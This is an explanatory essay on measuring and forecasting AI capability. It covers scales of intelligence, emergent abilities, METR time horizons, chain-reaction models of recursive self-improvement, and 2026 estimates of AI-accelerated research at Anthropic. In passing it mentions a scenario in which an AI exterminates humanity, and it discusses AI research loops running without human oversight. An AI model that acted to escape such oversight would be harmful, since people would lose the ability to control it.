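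It also doesn't put people on the same line as the models. Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged strengths, although the *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to believe both. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that human brains resemble one another, as do language models, so each group can have its own general factor. The two factors match poorly, and models look jagged when judged by ours. He imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has the same problem placing models and several levels of human skill on one chart, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models.

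Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". The letter's reply is "Smarter at what?" when Alexander warns of machines smarter than humans.

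We can often tell which of two minds is more intelligent without a scale. GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at practically everything, so Alexander can call it more intelligent without saying by how much or why. Comparing a 2026 model with a person is harder, because the model is far better at some tasks and worse at others, and the result depends on how much each task counts. If AI eventually did everything important better than people, as Aaronson imagines, the weighting wouldn't matter. Pinker's objection is therefore a weak argument that AI cannot surpass people. It is a much stronger argument against Yudkowsky's forecast, because the time AI takes to cross part of the scale depends on the length of that part, and ranking minds doesn't measure the distances between them.

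*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper drafted in 2026, makes a similar point about testing. If abilities don't lie on one line, a model could fail an obvious task and still have great general intelligence, or score brilliantly on an IQ test without having any broad ability.

### How much smarter?

How fast AI appears to be improving depends on which measure forecasters plot. Progress looks roughly like a straight line on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but like a steep exponential curve on METR's time horizon. Lewis argues that both graphs show essentially the same trend, with the vertical axis stretched differently.

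The formulas show why. Epoch AI and METR both fit a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ability − difficulty)))

where α sets how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. In Epoch AI's version, ability is the index itself. In METR's version, ability is the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the time that people need. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the index rises in a straight line and the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about six more tasks completed in every hundred.

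Taken literally, the two axes imply very different sizes for the same advance. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counts equally, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5.

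Lewis thinks the exponential may reflect something about people more than about AI. The time someone needs for a problem seems to grow exponentially as the problem gets harder for them. An adult recalls a multiplication table instantly, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics finds routine. Few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. But Lewis does not think the straight line is accurate either. Epoch AI's equal steps come from the curve it chose, and another curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. He found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so it contains little information beyond their order.

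Even an apparent change of pace can come from the tests. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length. Researchers also began to publish many more tests of reasoning around then, and on average the newer tests separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis suspects that this explains some of the acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Lizka (2026) warns more generally in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes and turning points on such charts mean little unless the scores have natural units.

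Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that the problem lies in the concept of intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring admitted in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, was whatever the tests test, and when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected experts' definitions, they found about seventy. Temperature is a more hopeful precedent. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so early thermometers differed in the size of a degree, and scientists settled the matter only after long work on both instruments and theory. Lewis thinks AI researchers could conceivably agree on a measure of intelligence in the same way, but that it would take more work than temperature did.

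Distances on the mouse-to-Einstein line also depend on the choice of scale. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. If equal distances represent equal differences in the quotient, the step from chimpanzee to human covers 71% of the distance from mouse to human. If they represent equal ratios, it covers 41%. The choice changes the lengths that Yudkowsky's forecast depends on, though not the order of the animals. Forecasters would most like to space the minds by how much work AI developers need to get from one to the next, but that amount of work is what they were supposed to estimate from the line.

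Lewis recommends asking narrower questions that can be answered in existing units. Someone worried about cyberattacks can count incidents or look at the price of insurance against them, and someone wondering what a better model is worth can look at what customers pay for it.

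## Boiling water and chain reactions

People who expect AI to change abruptly often compare it with the boiling of water, a phase change, or with a nuclear chain reaction, both of which depend on a threshold. An accurate scale doesn't necessarily show that a threshold is near. A thermometer measures water's temperature accurately up to 100 °C, but you couldn't tell from its readings alone that the water was about to turn into steam.

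### What would play the part of temperature

A litre of cold water expands by about 4% as it warms to 100 °C. Once it has boiled away, it fills nearly 1,700 litres as steam. Physicists describe such a change with a quantity they control, here the temperature, and a quantity that jumps, here the volume. Anyone who compares AI with boiling water has to say what corresponds to each. The quantity that jumps would be a model's score on some task. The controlled quantity could be the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers), the computing power used in training, or the length of training. Developers can raise one of these without the others, so no single quantity obviously corresponds to temperature.

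In early 2022, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a well-known case for expecting such changes, starting from Anderson's essay. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from greater scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp ones. For example, uranium sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Ten thousand cars might clear a motorway in 15 minutes, while twenty thousand take over an hour. Other changes are gradual, such as the spread of specialised trades as populations grew and fewer people had to farm.

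Steinhardt thought AI had already gone through several of these changes. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981, and programs that learn from large amounts of data became practical only as that price fell. GPT-3's score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Steinhardt dated his four main examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He inferred that sharp changes were becoming more common, so the trends that most AI researchers extrapolate would break more and more often. He admitted that his list probably favoured recent cases, which makes the shrinking gaps between examples weak evidence.

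Boiling can also be predicted from a quantity that changes smoothly. Water molecules constantly escape from the surface, and the pressure of the vapour they form rises smoothly with temperature, from about 2 kilopascals at 20 °C to 20 at 60 °C and 70 at 90 °C. Water boils, and its volume jumps, when this pressure matches that of the air above it, which is about 101 kilopascals at sea level. On top of Everest the air pressure is a third as high, and water boils at around 70 °C. A physicist who had only seen cold water could plot the vapour pressure and predict both boiling points. If AI is like this, researchers may be able to find a smoothly changing quantity that underlies each apparent jump.

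### Emergent abilities and how researchers scored them

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two meanings of "emergence" in discussions of language models. In the broad sense, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because developers design only its simple structure and the way it learns. In the narrower sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

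Jason Wei and colleagues started the argument about the narrower sense with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their summary for Stanford HAI, *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the example of two-digit multiplication, which only the larger versions of GPT-3 could do without explicit training.

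Wei and colleagues plotted test results for several families of models against the computation used to train them. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3's score stayed near zero as computation grew by several factors of ten, then rose well above zero at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much computation. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model beat guessing until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. The boiling analogy can allow for different families improving at different sizes, since the boiling point of water also varies, but the number of parameters alone cannot correspond to temperature.

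Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Take the addition of two four-digit numbers, with a five-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a single wrong digit counts as failure, it scores p⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
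|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% |

Accuracy on individual digits improves by 30 points from each row to the next, but the score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses their charts to show that the abrupt jump in accuracy became a gradual, predictable improvement. Adding more test questions also helped, because a model that is right 0.2% of the time will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

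They then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI, they examined 29 ways of scoring models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two of them, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for coming close. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, which nobody had thought of as improving in sudden jumps, by choosing a strict enough way of scoring them.

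Schaeffer and colleagues showed that researchers should not infer a phase change from a pass-or-fail graph. They did not show or claim that every jump was an illusion.

### Jumps that remain under better scores

The strongest later evidence for a threshold treats loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the equivalent of temperature. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On exam questions and school mathematics problems, all three scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly began to improve at about the same loss. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit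 for assigning some probability to the right answer.

Loss may therefore be a better analogue of temperature than model size is. A loss of 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss also depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Knowing the loss at which one ability appears doesn't tell researchers the loss at which the next one will.

Sharp changes also occur within a single training run. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic-like puzzles. After about 1,000 steps the networks got every training example right but nearly every new one wrong. Around step 100,000 they began to solve new examples, and by a million steps they were almost perfect. The researchers called this grokking. If they had stopped training at step 10,000, they would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

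In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It used trigonometry. This method had been growing steadily inside the network well before the scores on new examples rose, while memorised answers still dominated the output. The scores jumped as training removed the memorised answers. Grokking is thus a real change in what a network can do, with a smooth precursor that researchers can measure if they know what to look for. Nanda's team found this precursor only after they had worked out the network's method, which would be much harder to do for a large model.

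A sudden change reported by Anthropic researchers is harder to attribute to the choice of scoring method, because it appeared in the loss, which is about as gradual a measure as researchers have. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models go through a brief period early in training when the loss falls unusually fast. During that period, the models form components that spot a repeated sequence and continue it.

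Chance can also create a jump. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, networks of the same size split into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, but the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train a large model only once, so they see a failure at one size and a success at the next.

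Researchers have made some progress in forecasting these changes. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that further training on a particular task lets smaller models start to improve at it. By tracking how much this training lowered the size at which improvement starts, they could sometimes predict whether a model with four times as much computation would have the ability. That is a short range for a forecast, since by Aschenbrenner's estimates developers add that much effective compute in about seven months.

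### A hundred steps without a mistake

The arithmetic behind the five-digit answers applies to real work too. If a task has n steps, the model gets each right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then

chance of success = pⁿ

For a task of 100 steps this gives:

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
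| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on single steps rose from 95% to 99.9%, it would seem to have improved slightly at something it could already do. But it would go from almost certain failure to near-certain success on the whole task.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a model of AI agents in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time, like the constant chance that a radioactive atom decays. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount h, which is the 50% time horizon:

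chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Under this rule, a model is highly reliable only at tasks much shorter than its horizon. A model that succeeds half the time at five-hour tasks will succeed 99% of the time only at tasks 1/69 as long, or a little over four minutes. To reach 99% on one-hour tasks, it would need a horizon of 69 hours. If horizons keep doubling every three to four months, that will take another 11 to 15 months.

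Gus Hamilton later reanalysed METR's data and found that a falling risk may fit about as well. In that version, an agent that has survived the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next one. The two models and METR's own curve hardly differ on short tasks but give very different forecasts for long ones. For a horizon of five hours:

| Task length | Ord's constant risk | Hamilton's falling risk | METR's curve |
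|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 77% | 83% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 hours | 3% | 16% | 17% |

Hamilton's column sets the exponent on t/h to 0.6, the low end of his range for the best models, and METR's column uses a slope of 1. Few tests contain enough 25-hour tasks to show which column is right.

The formula pⁿ also assumes that no mistakes get corrected. If a model makes errors on 5% of steps, as in the first row of the earlier table, but learns to correct nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate falls to 0.5% and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. Ord suspected that error correction might explain why people's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer.

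Whether such a rise counts as a qualitative change depends on what has changed. If a model only makes fewer slips, its ability has improved incrementally, though the effect on its user may still be abrupt. For example, an employee might need ten hours to do a task by hand and two hours to check an AI's attempt, and have to do the task by hand if the attempt is bad. With a success rate of s, using the AI takes 2 + 10(1 − s) hours on average. That is almost 12 hours at 0.6%, which is slower than working by hand. The AI breaks even at 20% and takes only three hours at 90%. The success rate at which the employee should switch to the AI depends on how long checking takes, so this is a case of overtaking, like the tractor and the horse. Learning to repair mistakes is more plausibly a new kind of ability, though it too can improve by degrees.

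This kind of jump is less sharp than boiling. Going from 10% to 90% success on a 100-step task requires the error rate per step to fall about 22-fold, and the figure is almost the same for a task of 10,000 steps. If errors halved every year, each task would take four or five years to go from 10% to 90%, though longer tasks would reach 10% later. Boiling, by contrast, gets sharper as the number of molecules grows, and a kettle holds so many that the change is practically instantaneous.

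### The reproduction factor

The chain reaction is an analogy for a different route, feedback. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape and some are absorbed harmlessly, while others split further nuclei. The reproduction factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After g generations, a group of fissions has grown or shrunk by a factor of k^g:

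| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

A 2% change in k can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something stops it. Individual neutrons behave no differently when k passes 1. Each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k, so over many generations the number shrinks if k is just below 1 and grows if it is just above.

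A reaction can also amplify a good deal without sustaining itself. Below k = 1, a single fission leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

fissions, counting the first. That is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team made use of this in 1942 when they stacked graphite and uranium in layers under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew. The count rose faster and faster, but one divided by the count fell towards zero in a way they could extrapolate, so they knew roughly which layer would bring the pile to k = 1.

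On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod far enough to push k to about 1.0006. The reaction sustained itself, and Fermi let it run for a few minutes at about half a watt, less than a torch bulb needs. The experiment confirmed that people could start such a reaction on purpose, predict when it would start, and stop it.

The pile was easy to stop because some of its neutrons came out late. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred comes out seconds after the fission rather than immediately, but at k = 1.0006 the reaction could not grow without them, so the pile's power doubled only every minute or two. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, it would have doubled in about a second.

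### From neutrons to AI research

Yudkowsky is among those who have compared AI with Fermi's pile. An improvement to AI plays the part of a fission, and the question is how much further improvement it causes by making AI research more productive. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the closest counterpart to k:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, approval and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

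If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential benefit gets through, then R is 0.75 and improvements die away. If the company reorganises its testing so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2 even though the model is no more capable. A forecaster who waits for AI to reach a particular level of intelligence may therefore be tracking the wrong quantity.

Burtsev's model also separates speed from feedback. In its simplest form, more money, staff or computing power speeds up progress but does not change R, because the company both makes discoveries and uses up the easy problems more quickly. The speed of progress therefore does not show whether R is above 1. Fermi's pile, for example, was past the threshold when it was producing only half a watt.

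The delay limits the speed of growth here, as it did in Chicago. However fast the research goes, gains cannot multiply by more than R in the time it takes to build the next model and put it to work. If that takes six months and R is 1.2, the extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. If R is 2, it can double every six months.

In a reactor, k describes a single pile, but AI companies copy one another, hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, so an improvement at one can cause further improvements at another. Suppose there are two identical companies, and each improvement at one causes an average of 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. The combined k is 1.1, so the industry can be past the threshold of 1 even though neither company would be on its own.

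*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition. Better methods change how hard the next discovery is, and they also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. If a 1% improvement in methods raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% in total, with no extra staff or computing power, progress keeps accelerating by itself. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity, and in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1.

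Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on Epoch AI's index. Crossing it would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Anthropic's models used to gain roughly 15 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that rate, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.6 in a year, while a 15% gain multiplies it by 8. The calculation is rough, and they think the gain per point has been rising lately, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

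### Where neutrons are a poor guide

Unlike splitting nuclei in a chain reaction, making discoveries gets harder as more are made. Burtsev's formula represents this difficulty with σ, and he shows that its growth can end a period of self-amplification even if nothing else goes wrong. In an illustrative version where present methods reach their limit at 1 on a scale of ability, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at 0.8. If χa stays at 5, R falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5, dropping below 1 once ability passes 0.6. Self-amplification would therefore end well before the limit unless somebody found a new method.

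Computing power is the other big omission. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and more ideas are of little use without more tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly well in one version of their model, but not in a second version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. The two results imply opposite forecasts, and the data did not settle which is right.

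A neutron also only has to split a nucleus, whereas AI has many kinds of work to do. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might get much better at the narrow work of improving AI while gaining little on the broader tasks that most of the economy needs. The chain reaction would then take place inside AI companies, and outsiders would barely notice it. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists review this and other ways an acceleration could fizzle out, and they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They add that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback, which began years ago, to AI that develops its successors entirely by itself, which has not happened yet.

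### What Anthropic and METR measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. The company graded its work on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

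A company's results are open to doubt when it uses a model to grade itself, but the rise from under 1% in February is too large for slightly generous grading to explain. The bigger problem is that the share of tasks Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. By the same arithmetic as for software engineers, research would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26% instantly. For any larger speedup, the work that people still lead would have to go faster too.

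METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied its data on staff, computing power and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Their central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

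The answer depends heavily on how it is calculated. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Anthropic had run into the same problem in April. It found that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if it assumed the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it assumed the change came with the next model, Opus 4.6. The weakness Lewis identified also applies to a doubling on this index, because the index's points need not be equally large.

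METR's evaluators tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but they think other factors mattered more when it began in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from growth in training computation as well as from better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes computers for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Research has also got harder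 during the year of fast progress, so she puts the present figure at perhaps ten times. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which no company could achieve by hiring.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees surprisingly well. METR (2026) gave a lower estimate in July, when it considered what an eightfold increase in the company's code output would mean. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8, assuming that the code is as good as before and that AI helps with nothing else. The gap between 2.8 and ten must come from AI's help with the rest of the job, improvements since July, or an error in one of the estimates.

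Outsiders would have trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone with only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. He adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take on trust the finding that none is in sight.

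None of this gives a value for R. Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed the line for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which is progress at roughly twice the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause of the doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR likewise thought that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But both thresholds measure the speed of progress, and a pace that doubles and then holds steady is compatible with feedback that only just keeps up with the growing difficulty. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to estimate the feedback and the difficulty over several generations of models, much as Fermi's team took readings layer by layer.

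### Two reasons to expect no explosion

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who posts as aisnakeoil, responded to Anthropic's chart in September. He thinks people who see an intelligence explosion in it have skipped several steps. Handing a task to AI is different from automating it, automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and automating the process doesn't necessarily make progress faster, let alone self-reinforcing. Even if the chart's line for AI-led work reaches 100%, he expects that "it won't be a phase change", just as it wasn't in software engineering.

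One of his reasons is that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He suspects AI will worsen the slowdown, because researchers who consult the same few models will end up with similar ideas. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is some evidence against this at Anthropic, since it measured how good the models were rather than how busy the researchers were. But it covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and a shortage of original ideas might take more than a year to show.

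Narayanan's other reason is the one he gives for office jobs in general, that people will keep doing the work that falls between tasks. But a loop can be self-amplifying even with people in it. In Burtsev's terms, that depends on the fraction of each gain that reaches the next model, which can be high if people check AI's work efficiently. If people become the slowest part of the process as AI speeds up, the fraction will fall and Narayanan will be right. He would welcome that, since the same people can keep AI under control. He thinks a process with nobody in it would be dangerous, and that regulators should watch for that above all.

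Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, treats AI as a normal technology unless a discontinuity comes. Even then, he sees the important limit as how quickly everyone outside the AI companies can adapt. That limit could hold even if AI research became a chain reaction. Fermi's pile went critical in 1942, but no nuclear power station supplied a public grid until the 1950s.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued against the idea of a chain reaction in essays from 2014. Chip companies already have such a loop, he wrote. Thousands of engineers use powerful computers to design the next generation of chips, which go into better computers, and the result has been steady progress with no explosion. He argued that the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and a mind of intelligence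 N does N units a year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, even though the designer is more intelligent: a mind of 1 needs four years to design a mind of 2, which needs eight to design a mind of 4, which needs sixteen to design a mind of 8.

If the work grew in proportion to N, every doubling would take two years. If it grew as the square root of N, the doublings would take 1.4 years, then 1, then 0.7, and infinitely many would fit into less than five years. Naam's arithmetic is sound, and he applies the same test as Burtsev and the economists, but he could not know in 2014 which case AI would resemble.

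The acceleration at Anthropic seems to be evidence against the first case, but the minds Naam describes work without outside help. Anthropic kept adding staff and computing power all year, and nobody knows yet whether its progress would keep accelerating without those additions.

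## How forecasters test analogies

The chain-reaction analogy depends on a number that nobody has measured, and most of the other analogies have a similar gap. Forecasters still have to give a probability. They look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how often the outcome occurred. Then they attach a date to the forecast so that others can check it.

Take Jones's horses. Nobody can show that AI won't replace programmers as engines replaced horses, because the claim has no date. A forecaster would ask something narrower, such as whether the number of programmers in the United States will fall by half within ten years. Three cases from earlier comparisons give different answers. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by only 25% in the ten years after 1920. The number of horses kept elsewhere fell by 82% in five. Professional chess players stayed in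 business after computers overtook them. One case in three suggests a probability of 33%. With so few cases, many forecasters would use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

This gives 40%. A critic could object that engines replaced both groups of horses, so they should count as one case. If the forecaster keeps only the farm horses, the figure drops to 25%. The figure is uncertain, but the critic can now dispute a specific choice.

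### Structured analogies

People often forecast from analogies without any method. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) proposed one. An expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each is to the target, and matches each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derives the forecast, usually from the analogy the expert rated most similar.

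Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help.

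The jump to 60% may reflect better forecasters rather than the extra analogies, because experts were not randomly assigned to know two similar conflicts. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many people forecast each one. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices, again for eight conflicts, so a surprising result in one or two conflicts could shift the averages a lot.

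Still, the method addresses two faults in arguments about AI. Most writers use a single analogy, and listing horses, chess and Concorde together would show them that these cases suggest different outcomes. Many writers also know too little about the case they compare AI to. Jones overstated how fast horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, an error a historian of farming would have caught. But nobody has direct experience of machines overtaking people at most intellectual work, so no forecaster can fully meet the condition associated with 60% accuracy.

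The similarity ratings are a weak point too, since an expert may rate surface likeness instead of the relation that the analogy depends on.

### The trend on METR's chart

Forecasters can extend a trend instead of using an analogy, and the trend they use most is METR's time horizon. According to Williams's account of METR's figures, it has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three to four months since 2024. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 16 if it doubles every three months.

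In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart. According to Newsroom America, they added open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR needed the longer tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, as it had warned since May in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Cotra reported that even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

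With errors that large, it may seem odd to trust the trend at all. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The reason is simple. If every horizon is too short by the same factor c, then

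log(c × horizon) = log c + log(horizon)

so the whole line moves up on a logarithmic chart and its slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case the long tasks would be harder than their times suggest, and the true trend would be even faster.

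Even when the slope is reliable, it's unclear what the horizon means outside the test. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Its tasks are neater than most real work. Even within the test, a horizon is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

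Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be only 15 to 20 months behind if it followed the same trend from a lower starting point. More seriously, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is the right kind of evidence because it covers the work people want to forecast.

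### The baby and the S-curve

In a standard joke about extending trends, a parent reports that their baby has doubled its weight in three months and is on course to weigh trillions of kilograms by the age of ten. The arithmetic is correct, since ten years contain forty periods of three months, and 3.5 kilograms doubled forty times is about 3.8 trillion kilograms.

The joke works because other babies are an excellent reference class. Everyone has seen them grow up, and people know roughly how much an adult weighs. A real baby's growth also slows early, since a baby that doubles its birth weight in four or five months takes about two more years to double it again. Nobody has seen an AI finish growing, so forecasters can learn from the joke that a trend will bend, but not when it will.

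Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, thought the bend had already come. The three researchers, two of them at the Wharton business school, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is the date of the bend, after which growth slows. Their best fit put the bend at 6 June 2025. They wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast. They added that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

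The formula gives a rough ceiling for their curve. At the bend, the exponent is zero and the horizon is L/2, so the ceiling, L, is twice the curve's horizon in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to that point, it was lower in June, and the ceiling was below about four and a half hours.

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", because the next model released did not fit the predicted curve. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, was probably above the ceiling too. METR had measured it in December, but it was not among the 15 models.

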